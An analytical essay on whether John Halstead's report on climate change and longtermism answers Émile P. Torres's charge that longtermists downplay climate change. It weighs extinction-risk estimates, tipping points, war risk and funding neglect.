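# John Halstead's "Climate Change and Longtermism" Report as a Reply to Torres

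## Why Torres says longtermists dismiss climate change

*Climate change & longtermism* (2022) is a book-length report by the researcher John Halstead on how far global warming threatens humanity's long-term future. Halstead found that warming is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction. Some readers have since treated the report as an answer to Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and intellectual historian who had argued a year earlier that a school of thought called longtermism leads its followers to downplay climate change. Halstead did not present the report as a reply to Torres, and whether it answers Torres depends on what Torres had argued.

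Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future, thousands of years ahead and beyond, is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be very many of them, and that present actions can change how their lives go or whether they live at all. The view grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Crary's (2023) hostile history, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, recounts that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the movement, which first focused on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms.

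An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse without recovery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002 and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord also worked. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed most people alive would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, though a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might.

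Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", came to the subject as an insider. By their own account in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they spoke at longtermist organisations and published dozens of articles in defence of the view. By the end of 2019 they had decided that it was bad philosophy and that people could use it to "justify" extreme actions. Halstead came from the other side of the argument. He had helped to set up a climate fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, and he wrote the report as research for a book by MacAskill. The exchange unfolded over about sixteen months:

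- **July 2021.** Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, attacks longtermism in the American magazine Current Affairs, in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*.
- **October 2021.** Torres publishes a fuller critique, *Against Longtermism*, in the online magazine Aeon. Defenders of longtermism post replies.
- **August 2022.** MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* brings longtermism to a general audience. It treats AI and biological weapons as graver threats than climate change, as The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* notes. Halstead's report appears the same year among the book's supplementary materials.
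- **22 November 2022.** Torres returns to the subject in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022).

### From the size of the future to the weight of a disaster

Torres writes in Current Affairs, "Care about the long term, I like to say, but don't be a longtermist." They believe that when someone is born makes no moral difference, and that people alive now should make sacrifices for those who will live with a damaged climate centuries from now.

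Torres criticizes a more demanding doctrine than the one defined above. On Torres's reading, longtermists believe that nothing matters as much as humanity fulfilling its potential, which they picture as an immense population spread across the universe, much of it living in computer simulations. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, do defend something close to the first part of this. Their "strong longtermism" holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. In his book, MacAskill defends a less demanding view.

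Torres's argument starts from Bostrom's calculation that 10²³ biological humans could exist if people settled the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Torres asks the reader to choose between lifting one billion living people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of that future population. That percentage is one ten-trillionth, and one ten-trillionth of 10²³ is 10 billion people, ten times the number helped today. Anyone who compares only the number of people helped must therefore choose the far future.

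Torres's example does not specify how large the benefit to each future person is, and escape from extreme poverty is a large benefit. They also treat both results as certain. If the benefits per person are equal, the far-future option does less expected good once its chance of success drops below one in ten.

Longtermists do take probabilities into account, but the populations they consider are so large that the conclusion usually still holds. A second case, which Torres takes from Greaves and MacAskill, assumes "only" 10¹⁴ lives to come. Reducing the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = one million lives on average. Torres imagines a choice between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this amount. Torres says the theory treats them as equally good, so one might as well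 flip a coin. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, makes the general point that on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have "enormous expected value".

If nearly all value lies in the future, a disaster matters mainly because of whether humanity can recover from it. Even a disaster that humanity recovers from would kill people and cause some delay, but one with no recovery would also eliminate everything that would have followed.

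Torres then takes a premise from longtermists themselves, that climate change will probably not destroy humanity's long-term future unless it sets off a runaway greenhouse. This is self-reinforcing warming that continues until the planet is uninhabitable, as probably happened on Venus. Torres agrees that the best current science makes this unlikely, though not impossible, and instead expects lethal heat, famine, mass migration, ecological collapse and war. Humanity could survive these disasters, dreadful as they are, so Torres argues that the people who suffer them hardly count in a longtermist ranking, however many there are.

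The effect is strong even with cautious figures. If warming killed one billion people and humanity then recovered, those deaths would weigh as much as a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 10¹⁴ future lives to extinction. If the number of future lives were 10²³, the equivalent chance of extinction would be 1 in 100 trillion.

In the Aeon essay, Torres illustrates the same thought by imagining a climate catastrophe that cuts the human population by 75 per cent for two thousand years. On the cosmic scale, they write, this would amount to a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two. The toe heals, as the population does, and the injury doesn't affect the man's later life. The pain is also very brief, since if humanity's future lasts a trillion years, two thousand years correspond to about six seconds of the man's life.

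For the people living through it, a 75 per cent loss from a population of eight billion would mean six billion fewer people alive, and it would last for some eighty generations. Torres thinks a moral theory on which this amounts to a stubbed toe is mistaken, whatever the climate models predict.

### What Bostrom, Ord and Tallinn said

Torres supports this reading mostly with quotations, several of which read differently in context. The best known is from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where Bostrom called a recoverable breakdown of global civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". His examples were nuclear war and a pandemic. Torres leaves out the next sentence, where Bostrom said that in our moral attitudes we should perhaps view both a recoverable collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

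The omission is unfair to Bostrom's tone, but it does less damage to Torres's argument, because someone can regard two outcomes as unimaginably bad and still give all their spare money to preventing one of them. Torres also quotes Bostrom's warning against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", which is about how to spend that money. Context helps Bostrom more with a third quotation, that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk. Torres drops the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians", which show that Bostrom was describing what follows from one moral theory.

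*The Future of Humanity* also discusses warming directly. Bostrom cited an estimate from the Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government, that unchecked warming would do harm equal to a permanent cut of 5 to 20 per cent in consumption per person. He called this "a huge harm", but noted that world output per person had grown by about 860 per cent over the twentieth century. He concluded that the economic effects of warming would be "completely swamped" by other influences on growth. Torres quotes this conclusion but leaves out Bostrom's qualification that it could change if the best current climate models were radically overhauled.

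Torres's complaint about averages is fair even with the proviso restored. Growth in world income does nothing for residents of the Maldives who lose their homeland, or for the 18 million people in Bangladesh who Torres notes may be displaced by climate change by 2050. But the passage is weak evidence for the cosmic argument, because Bostrom was comparing growth rates within a single century, and someone with no interest in the far future could make the same comparison.

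In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. He asked readers not to treat such figures as precise, since he meant them to show only the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes. The two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, so AI would still be the larger risk even if both were quite imprecise.

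Torres presents Ord's climate estimate as a "mere" 1 in 1,000, but by longtermist arithmetic that is a large risk. If 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead and a catastrophe would prevent all of them, a 1-in-1,000 chance amounts to an expected loss of 100 billion lives, many times the number of people now living. Ord's estimate therefore makes climate change a very large problem that looks small only beside AI. Yet nearly all of that expected loss comes from the slim chance that warming ends humanity's future. The famines and heatwaves Torres lists are far more likely to claim victims, but those victims add almost nothing to the total. Torres objects to this result, which Ord's figures illustrate better than the word "mere" suggests.

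The Current Affairs essay opens with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to research on existential risk. He told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Taken strictly, this is too strong, because a collapse of civilization without recovery would also qualify, and climate change might cause one through famine or war without runaway warming. But the remark is about whether climate change counts as an existential risk, and Tallinn could have made it while believing that climate change is terrible.

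Torres traces Tallinn's view of climate change to Bostrom's influence, which is plausible because Tallinn has funded Bostrom's institute. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), Tallinn said that he compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and he named AI, synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns" as his top three existential risks. Someone who considers neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives, can rank climate change lower without appealing to 10²³ future people.

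### Three claims inside the charge

When Torres says that longtermists dismiss climate change, the charge can mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **The scientific claim:** longtermists hold a false view of climate science, and so underrate the chance that warming ends civilisation or cripples it for good.
- **The ranking claim:** even with the science right, longtermist theory ranks climate harm too low, because it gives so little weight to suffering that humanity outlives.
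- **The complacency claim:** people who absorb the theory come to care less about climate change, and do less about it, than they otherwise would.

Torres spent little effort on the scientific claim in 2021. In Current Affairs, they cite a warning of "untold suffering" signed by more than 11,000 scientists and describe the coming damage at length. Few longtermists would dispute most of that description, and it doesn't include an estimate of existential risk. In the Aeon essay, Torres calls climate change a dire threat that could erase island nations and kill millions. But Torres's own argument takes a low risk of extinction as a premise, granting that climate change probably would not compromise humanity's potential over the trillions of years to come.

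The Aeon essay mainly argues that longtermism ranks climate change low and makes people complacent about it. Torres connects the two claims in a single passage, arguing that longtermism inclines people to be "insouciant" about climate change because it gives so little weight to a disaster humanity would survive. The comparison to a stubbed toe is part of the claim about ranking. Torres stipulates that humanity recovers, so better climate science could not answer the comparison. A defender of longtermism would have to show that the theory does not imply the comparison, or that the implication is acceptable.

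Torres bases the charge of complacency on statements by a few very rich men. Elon Musk said in 2021 that current carbon levels worried him less than the prospect of accelerating emissions, and the investor Peter Thiel complained in 2014 that people spent "way too much time thinking about climate change" and too little on AI. Torres suggests that longtermism appeals to such people because it excuses them from worrying about warming and poverty and lets them believe they are morally better for it.

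This is weak evidence for a claim about cause and effect. Thiel also backed a candidate in 2016 whom Torres calls a climate denier, so ordinary politics could explain his view. Torres does not compare longtermists' donations or votes with those of similar people who have never encountered longtermism. A remark by an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism is stronger evidence. The employee urged colleagues to show more appreciation of how severe climate change is, since the movement might otherwise lose credibility and put off potential members. Torres reads this as concern for marketing, which is reasonable given the words quoted. The remark also suggests that at least one member had noticed the attitude Torres describes.

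The philosopher Rupert Read took up the complacency claim in The Conversation in 2022. He endorsed Torres's essay and wrote that Thiel and Tallinn urge people to worry less about the climate. He went further than Torres had by leaving open the possibility that ecological catastrophe is an existential threat, and a foreseeable one, which makes the dispute about the science again. Torres moved in the same direction that November. The newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) introduced Torres's article with the message that it is dangerous to claim that climate change poses no existential threat.

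## How Halstead estimates the risk of extinction from climate change

Halstead started his research for MacAskill in 2021 and was still adding figures to the report in August 2022. Torres's name does not appear in the executive summary, the acknowledgments or the chapter headings. In the chapter on extinction, Halstead argues instead with Ord, whose estimate of 1 in 1,000 he considers several orders of magnitude too high. Both men are longtermists who consider the risk small, and Halstead had done research for the climate section of Ord's book.

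What We Owe the Future's *Supplementary Materials* include both Halstead's report and a separate study by Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Good Judgment's panel of proven forecasters considered 22 questions about long-term climate risk, including the risk of extinction.

Halstead works from emissions to warming, and from warming to its effects, asking at each step how likely an outcome is. He complains that most published emissions scenarios are warnings about what would happen if policy failed, and that few researchers say how probable they think the scenarios are.

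### From emissions to warming

Climate scientists describe possible futures with standard pathways of greenhouse gas concentrations, such as RCP8.5, which is very high, and RCP4.5, which is medium-low. Many researchers used to assume that existing policies would lead to RCP8.5 or to a pathway between the two. Halstead argues that RCP4.5 is now the most likely result of existing policies, and that stricter policies will probably reduce emissions further.

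Much of Halstead's case concerns coal. To follow RCP8.5, the world would have to burn far more coal per person than it does today, yet solar power has become cheap much faster than modellers expected. None of 2,905 projections for the decade to 2020 had the cost of solar installations falling by more than 6 per cent a year, but it fell by 15 per cent a year. Recent versions of RCP8.5 also assume that average world income reaches $140,000 per person by 2100 while clean energy makes little progress. Halstead finds this combination implausible, and he puts the chance of that pathway closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100.

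For the emissions scenario RCP4.5, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives a best estimate of about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. In his summary, Halstead puts the chance of 4°C on current policy at about 5 per cent, but in his chapter on warming he gives a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 3.5°C. The 3.5°C figure is for emissions that follow RCP4.5, while the 4°C figure matches a 2021 study by Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery, who also allowed for uncertainty about emissions.

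Either figure is far below older estimates. In 2015 the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of more than 6°C at 11 per cent, and Halstead now puts it well below 1 per cent. Lower emissions explain part of the change. The rest comes from better knowledge of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO₂). The IPCC narrowed its range in 2021 by combining temperature records, studies of physical processes and evidence from ancient climates. Sensitivity could now be very high only if several partly independent kinds of evidence were wrong in the same direction.

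The risk of extinction, though, depends more on the worst case than on the likely one. The IPCC uses an estimate that fossil fuel resources contain about 12 trillion tonnes of carbon, but this counts whole coal seams, including deep ones from which miners might extract only a fifth. Estimates of the recoverable amount range from about 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. Halstead assumes 3 trillion, more than six times what people have burned since 1750. Burning it all would most likely cause about 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

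Companies could reach the deepest coal only by burning seams underground and drawing off the gas, a method that engineers have failed to make commercially viable for more than a century. Halstead estimates that without this method, the recoverable total would be about 1.2 trillion tonnes and the likely warming 3.5°C. Warming is also harder to predict at the top of the range, because the IPCC has high confidence that it stays proportional to total emissions up to 1.5 trillion tonnes of carbon, but only medium confidence from there to 3 trillion.

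### Whether warming could run away

Halstead considers a runaway greenhouse the most plausible route to extinction. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, which evaporates more water. In a full runaway, this continues until no surface water remains. A less extreme state, the "moist greenhouse", begins at an average surface temperature of about 67°C, compared with 15°C today. The oceans would take hundreds of millions of years to escape into space, but heat and crop failure would make the planet uninhabitable long before that.

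The risk depends on how much CO₂ people could put into the atmosphere. Halstead gives these concentrations:

| Situation | CO₂, parts per million (ppm) |
|---|---|
| Before industrialisation | 278 |
| When Halstead wrote | 415 |
| RCP4.5 in 2100 | about 550 |
| RCP8.5 in 2100 | about 900 |
| Possible cloud tipping point | 1,200 to 2,200 |
| After burning all recoverable fuel | about 1,600 |
| Runaway greenhouse, at the very least | 3,000 |

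The bottom row is based mainly on work by Ramses Ramirez and colleagues, whose model came close to a runaway greenhouse at 3,300ppm under "the most alarmist assumptions possible". Several other studies put the threshold for a moist or runaway greenhouse at 10,000ppm or far higher. Max Popp and colleagues found a transition to a moist greenhouse at 1,500ppm, but on an imaginary planet with no land and an ocean 50 metres deep. Halstead adjusts their figure to about 4,400ppm for Earth, and Popp told him the work was more relevant to planets around other stars.

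In his summary, Halstead writes that models and past climates suggest that burning fossil fuels cannot cause a runaway greenhouse effect. He is more cautious in the chapter itself, where he quotes Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson, who thought it very unlikely but could not rule it out because scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly. One researcher told him that burning all the fossil fuels would carry a 10 per cent chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse.

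Halstead thinks 10 per cent is too high. He adds that the unknown dangers from CO₂ and the unknown danger of a new ice age without it might roughly cancel out. That could matter when deciding whether emissions raise total risk, but it doesn't make runaway warming less likely.

Ancient climates are better evidence. About 56 million years ago, the world was roughly 17°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, with CO₂ near 2,300ppm, and runaway warming did not follow. Many mammals evolved smaller bodies, but the only known extinctions were among single-celled organisms on the seafloor. It was even warmer about 90 million years ago, again with no apparent rise in extinctions.

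Before the Cretaceous period, which began 145 million years ago, warming often accompanied ecological disaster. The worst case came 252 million years ago, when eruptions in Siberia released 30 to 40 trillion tonnes of carbon and about 90 per cent of marine species died out. Halstead draws on the geologist Paul Wignall, who blames the geography of Pangea, the supercontinent that then held nearly all the world's land. Rain removes CO₂ from the air by weathering rock, but little rain reached Pangea's vast interior. The continent also had a relatively short coastline, which left less shallow sea where limestone could form and store carbon. After Pangea broke up, massive eruptions did far less harm.

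Halstead admits that the explanation is uncertain. The Siberian eruptions also broke through salt deposits and released gases that destroy ozone, which may be why so much life on land died. In any case, the eruptions released at least ten times as much carbon as people could recover from fossil fuels.

This is strong evidence against runaway warming, but it is less informative about whether people would survive. The warming 56 million years ago was much slower, at about 0.05°C per century, compared with about 2°C per century on RCP4.5. Halstead therefore looks at the end of the last ice age, when parts of Europe and North America warmed by several degrees within a century or two. Few plant species went extinct, but many large mammals did. He is more than 90 per cent confident that human hunting was the main cause, although he reports that specialists are about evenly divided. The comparison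 with ancient species is also limited because people now depend on farming, which none of those species did.

### The tipping points Halstead fears most

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The tipping point that worries Halstead most is the breakup of stratocumulus clouds, which form low decks that reflect sunlight. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the decks broke up once CO₂ passed about 1,200ppm, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming that had already occurred. Under other assumptions about air circulation, the threshold is as high as 2,200ppm.

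Scientists disagree about whether such a sudden change is realistic. The geological record can't settle the question, because the change would take years to decades and the best temperature data for the relevant period have only one sample about every 4,000 years. Halstead thinks the chance of reaching 1,200ppm before 2100 is probably below 0.1 per cent.

Halstead expects the consequences to be terrible. In the summary he says that hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, but in the chapter he predicts the starvation of "billions of millions", evidently a slip, so it is unclear whether he meant millions or billions. He thinks farming would continue at high latitudes and civilisation would survive in a much reduced state. But the heat would last tens of thousands of years and make it harder to recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic.

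The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, could also collapse. In models, the chance of a collapse is 1 to 5 per cent for 4°C of warming and nearly 50 per cent for 8°C. Halstead thinks the models understate the risk, partly because they leave out meltwater from Greenland. A collapse would cool the North Atlantic region and probably weaken the monsoons that farmers in India and West Africa depend on. One study found that it would reduce the share of British land suitable for crops from 32 to 7 per cent without irrigation. Halstead expects rich countries to adapt at considerable cost, and worries most about poor farming countries.

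His third concern is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse could raise the sea by about 5 metres over a century and flood many large cities, especially in Asia. He puts the most likely rise this century under current policy at 75 centimetres. He writes that sea level is deeply uncertain beyond 3°C of warming.

Halstead rejects the claim by Will Steffen and colleagues in 2018 that, beyond 2°C of warming, feedbacks could push the planet into a "Hothouse Earth". Their diagram shows about 6°C of warming, reached over millennia. But the feedbacks they list add only 0.47°C by 2100, and Halstead finds no explanation for most of the rest. He also notes that the world was about 3°C warmer three million years ago and did not enter such a state.

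### Three calculations of the direct risk

Direct risk is the risk that the physical effects of warming directly cause extinction or collapse. Halstead calculates only the risk of extinction, in three ways. Each time, he multiplies the chance of extreme emissions by the chance that they would cause extinction.

| Route to extinction | Chance of the emissions | Chance that they prove fatal | Risk over all time |
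|---|---|---|---|
| Moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| Break-up of cloud decks | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

The middle column is deliberately pessimistic. In the first row, Halstead uses the 10 per cent estimate that he thinks is too high. In the second, he assumes that nobody survives 10°C, although Weitzman, who proposed that threshold, said it might not cause human extinction. In the third, he gives Schneider's cloud result a 50 per cent chance of being right and assumes that the resulting heat would certainly kill everyone, which he does not believe. Based on these results, he says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000.

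The totals are therefore small almost entirely because of the low probabilities in the emissions column. Halstead gets 1 in 500,000 by imagining that efforts to cut emissions stall indefinitely, perhaps because steel, cement and heavy transport prove too hard to clean up. Even then, he gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would burn all the recoverable fossil fuels, since a world with stagnant technology would struggle to reach the deepest coal. For the combined probability to be 1 in 500,000, the rest of the scenario must have a probability of about 1 in 500.

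One of Halstead's reviewers thought 1 in 100 was more plausible than 1 in 1,000. Using that figure would make the first two results ten times larger, at 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 300,000. If the chance of reaching the cloud threshold also rose tenfold, the third result would be 1 in 20,000, which is above the level that Halstead struggles to exceed.

His emissions figure is also hard to reconcile with his odds for RCP8.5. On that pathway, people burn another 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon by 2100, when they are emitting about 33 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, they would burn the remaining 0.8 trillion in about 25 years. If RCP8.5 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of burning all the carbon can be 1 in 500,000 only if people stop short of that in at least 499 of every 500 RCP8.5 futures.

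They might well stop, because the last of the coal is the hardest to extract. But if they continued in just one in ten such futures, the chance of burning everything would be 1 in 10,000, and the risk from 10°C of warming would be 1 in 60,000.

The calculation also omits a faster route to extreme emissions. Halstead thinks advanced AI could plausibly cause explosive economic growth this century, and people might then burn all the fuel within decades. He considers this unlikely because the same technology would probably make clean energy cheap, but he doesn't estimate the probability.

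None of these changes brings the direct risk near 1 in 1,000, so Halstead's disagreement with Ord still stands, though 1 in 100,000 looks too low for an upper limit. Their estimates differ partly because Ord's figure covers more than extinction, but only over the next hundred years. Burning all the fuel would take about 400 years if efforts to cut emissions stalled, so Halstead thinks the direct risk for this century is at least ten times smaller than his totals.

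### War between major powers

Indirect risk is the risk that climate change leads to catastrophe through something else, chiefly war between major powers. Halstead thinks the most plausible path is that damage to farming leads to civil conflict, which then draws in other states. Some evidence supports the last step. Kristian Gleditsch and colleagues found that a civil war raises the chance of a military dispute between two states by 50 to 80 per cent, though such disputes usually fall short of war.

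Refugees can have a similar effect. Idean Salehyan found that an extra 100,000 refugees raises the chance of a military dispute between neighbouring states from about 1.2 to 2.2 per cent, if the states are not democracies and have no civil war. But most people who flee floods and storms stay within their own country, and many soon return. Halstead gives little weight to wars over water. A study of the years 1948 to 2000 found none, and the commission that manages the Indus river for India and Pakistan kept working through two wars between them.

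He then asks which major powers might fight. The United States could go to war with China over Taiwan or with Russia over Eastern Europe, but Halstead sees little role for the climate in either case. He finds it more plausible that climate change would contribute to a war between India and Pakistan, where about 40 per cent of workers are in agriculture, or between India and China. Each pair has nuclear weapons, a disputed border and a history of war. In August 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of war between India and China before 2035 at 20 per cent. When the risk is already that high, even a small contribution from climate change could matter.

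Halstead combined these considerations in a model. His best guess is that the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. The best guess is higher than any of his three results for direct extinction.

Halstead cites estimates that the chance of a war between major powers before 2100 is about 1 in 3. Suppose, for illustration, that climate change accounts for one percentage point of that. His best guess would then mean that 1 in 1,000 of the wars caused by climate change ends in existential catastrophe, and his upper figure would mean that 1 in 10 does. A reader who agrees with Halstead about the climate, but thinks a war with modern weapons would be fairly likely to cause permanent collapse, would therefore end up near his upper figure.

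Halstead warns that such models can create "false precision" and anchor readers on a number that nobody has scrutinised. He also says there is essentially no literature on many of the steps. He published the figures anyway because people who refuse to quantify a risk still have to judge how much it matters, and numbers make it easier to see where they disagree. Given his warning, the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is safer to rely on than the best guess alone.

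## Whether a low extinction risk answers Torres's charge

Halstead estimated how likely climate change is to end humanity's future, but Torres had mostly attacked the way longtermists rank disasters that humanity would survive. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, had tried to separate the issues before Halstead's report came out. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit asks whether longtermists care about climate change, whether it could cause extinction or a collapse without recovery, and whether "existential risk" is the right name for it.

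Balwit answers that longtermists do care about climate change. They study it, debate nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), and have helped to move millions of dollars to climate charities. They disagree about whether it could cause extinction or collapse, and Balwit thinks the answer should determine whether it is called an existential risk. She points out that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not excuse the murder.

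In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprints much of Balwit's essay with comments in between, and denies ever saying that longtermists don't care about climate change. The denial is literally true, but Torres's Aeon essay called longtermists "insouciant", so Balwit's reading was understandable.

Torres concedes more on the science. They "would tentatively agree that climate change is unlikely to prevent us" from subjugating nature, colonising space and simulating enormous populations on computers. The tone is sarcastic, but Torres does accept that warming probably leaves humanity's "potential" intact, in the sense they think longtermists give the word.

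### A premise Torres already granted

The Aeon essay assumes that warming probably won't end humanity's future, and objects that longtermists then give most climate harm little weight. Halstead's evidence supports the assumption but can't answer the objection. It even makes the objection slightly stronger, because a lower risk gives longtermists less reason to worry about warming. With 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the estimated risk from Ord's 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 lowers the expected loss from 100 billion lives to 1 billion.

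Balwit complains that Torres never argues that climate change is an existential risk. Torres replies that they didn't need to, because they were using the longtermists' vocabulary to criticise it. Torres objects that the longtermists' definition puts a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve in the same category as 800 million good years at today's level of technology. They say climate change would "absolutely" be an existential risk on a more reasonable definition, but they don't supply one, so nobody can test the claim against Halstead's figures.

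Another reply to the Aeon essay, *Remarks about longtermism*, says that much of the criticism applies to a technological utopianism that some early longtermists favoured, not to longtermism in general. Balwit similarly writes that humanity might fulfil its potential by living peacefully on Earth for a billion years. Torres replies that they were criticising the version of longtermism found in the work of Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. A longtermist who drops the utopian parts avoids the complaint about 800 million good years, but the complaint about the stubbed toe is harder to avoid because it requires only that the future be very long and that lives in it count.

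Torres and Balwit disagree most deeply about whether it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Balwit compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. The world may be full of people again thousands of years after the first war, but it stays empty after the second. She counts the missing lives as a loss. Torres asks the reader to think of Jack, who could have been born twenty years ago but wasn't, and says that nobody has reason to mourn him.

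Torres illustrates the point with two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people a thousand years from now. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born a thousand years from now. If only total wellbeing matters, and the totals are equal, then Joey and Suzy do the same harm, but Torres thinks that only Joey does anything terrible.

Joey's victims are not alive today either, so Torres is not indifferent to future generations. Torres objects only to counting it as a loss when a possible person never exists. By that standard, emitting CO₂ is like hiding the bomb, because it hurts people who will exist. Balwit replies that every theory about the value of possible people has consequences that most of us find hard to accept, so one such consequence doesn't refute a theory. She is right, but neither her reply nor any estimate of future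 warming can resolve the disagreement.

### Where the next dollar should go

Halstead has a more direct answer to the charge of dismissing climate change. In *Climate change and longtermism*, the summary he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asks what people should do now to have the greatest possible impact, given how the rest of society spends its resources. This is a question about priorities on the margin, meaning where the next unit of money or work should go. He calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world and wants governments to spend more on it. But he thinks engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war are more pressing on the margin because they are so neglected.

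According to Balwit, philanthropists were spending $5 billion to $9 billion a year on climate change, and governments and companies hundreds of billions more, while longtermist causes received about $200 million a year.

If each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good, an extra dollar does half as much good when twice as much is already being spent. On Balwit's figures for philanthropic spending, the next dollar should then go to climate change only if doubling the climate money would do at least 25 to 45 times as much good as doubling the longtermist money. Real problems don't follow such a neat rule, but someone could accept this reasoning without believing that climate change is minor.

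To show how neglected the other global catastrophic risks are, Halstead asked readers to imagine that only a few hundred people thought climate change important and that philanthropists spent a few million dollars a year on it. He wrote that this is how bad things are for those other risks, "and then some". A commenter on the forum agreed that the world badly underinvests in them but thought the comparison overstated. Governments spend a lot of money and attention on nuclear weapons, and biodefence has received billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, two funders with priorities close to Halstead's, were by then spending hundreds of millions a year between them. The commenter also blamed the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny budget largely on political disagreement, which more donations might not fix.

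Halstead replied, "These are good points, I will amend", although a later copy of the forum summary still has the original passage. The correction greatly reduces the funding gap his argument relies on. If philanthropists spend $10 billion on climate change, that is 2,000 times the spending on a risk that receives $5 million, but only about 33 times the spending on one that receives $300 million. The argument still favours the other risks, but a reader who believes that climate change does unusually great harm could now reasonably disagree.

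A field can also contain neglected work that its averages don't show. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, a forum post signed by Nir, quotes Halstead's report as an example of longtermists' relative dismissal of the problem. Nir accepts that AI and biological risks tend to be much more urgent, but argues that the best climate projects can still be better than weaker projects on those risks. Nir suggests research on how warming might lead to extinction, and work on geoengineering and nuclear power, which many environmentalists reject. Halstead has himself worked on a climate fund, which fits this view.

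The argument from neglect shows that a person can give to other causes without thinking like the longtermists Torres describes, but it doesn't show that longtermists rank climate harm correctly. If AI risk and climate change received equal funding, neglect would give no reason to favor AI risk, but a strong longtermist who considered AI the greater threat to humanity's future would still favor it. Torres objects to favoring it for that reason.

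### Counting only people alive today

Halstead makes a further reply that could answer Torres on Torres's own terms. He says his ranking also holds if only present generations matter. In that case, the ranking would not depend on Jack, simulated people or the size of the Virgo Supercluster.

Halstead doesn't convert his extinction estimate into expected deaths, but a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000. Torres wrote in Aeon that climate change would kill millions, and Balwit says that longtermists agree. Even one million deaths would be more than twelve times the 80,000. Since Halstead's figure covers all future centuries, most of the 80,000 would be people who haven't been born yet.

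So for someone who counts only the living, ordinary deaths from heat, hunger and disease matter far more than the chance that warming ends the species. Halstead's main finding, that this chance is tiny, does almost nothing to support his ranking on these terms. The ranking depends on how large and how neglected the other risks are. He cites forecasts for them, and the same arithmetic gives a rough comparison:

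| Event | Probability Halstead gives | Deaths assumed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction directly from warming, over all time | at most about 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Existential catastrophe indirectly from warming, upper figure | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Synthetic biology kills over 10 per cent of people by 2100 | about 7 per cent | 800 million | 56 million |
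| AI causes extinction by 2100 | about 4 per cent | 8 billion | 320 million |

The second row assumes the catastrophe kills everyone, though it might not. The third uses the smallest number of deaths that would count as a catastrophe, so the true figure would be higher. If ordinary climate deaths reach only a few million, Halstead's claim about present generations holds by a wide margin. If they reach tens of millions, climate change comes close to the minimum estimate for synthetic biology, and the choice between them depends mostly on how much good an extra dollar can do.

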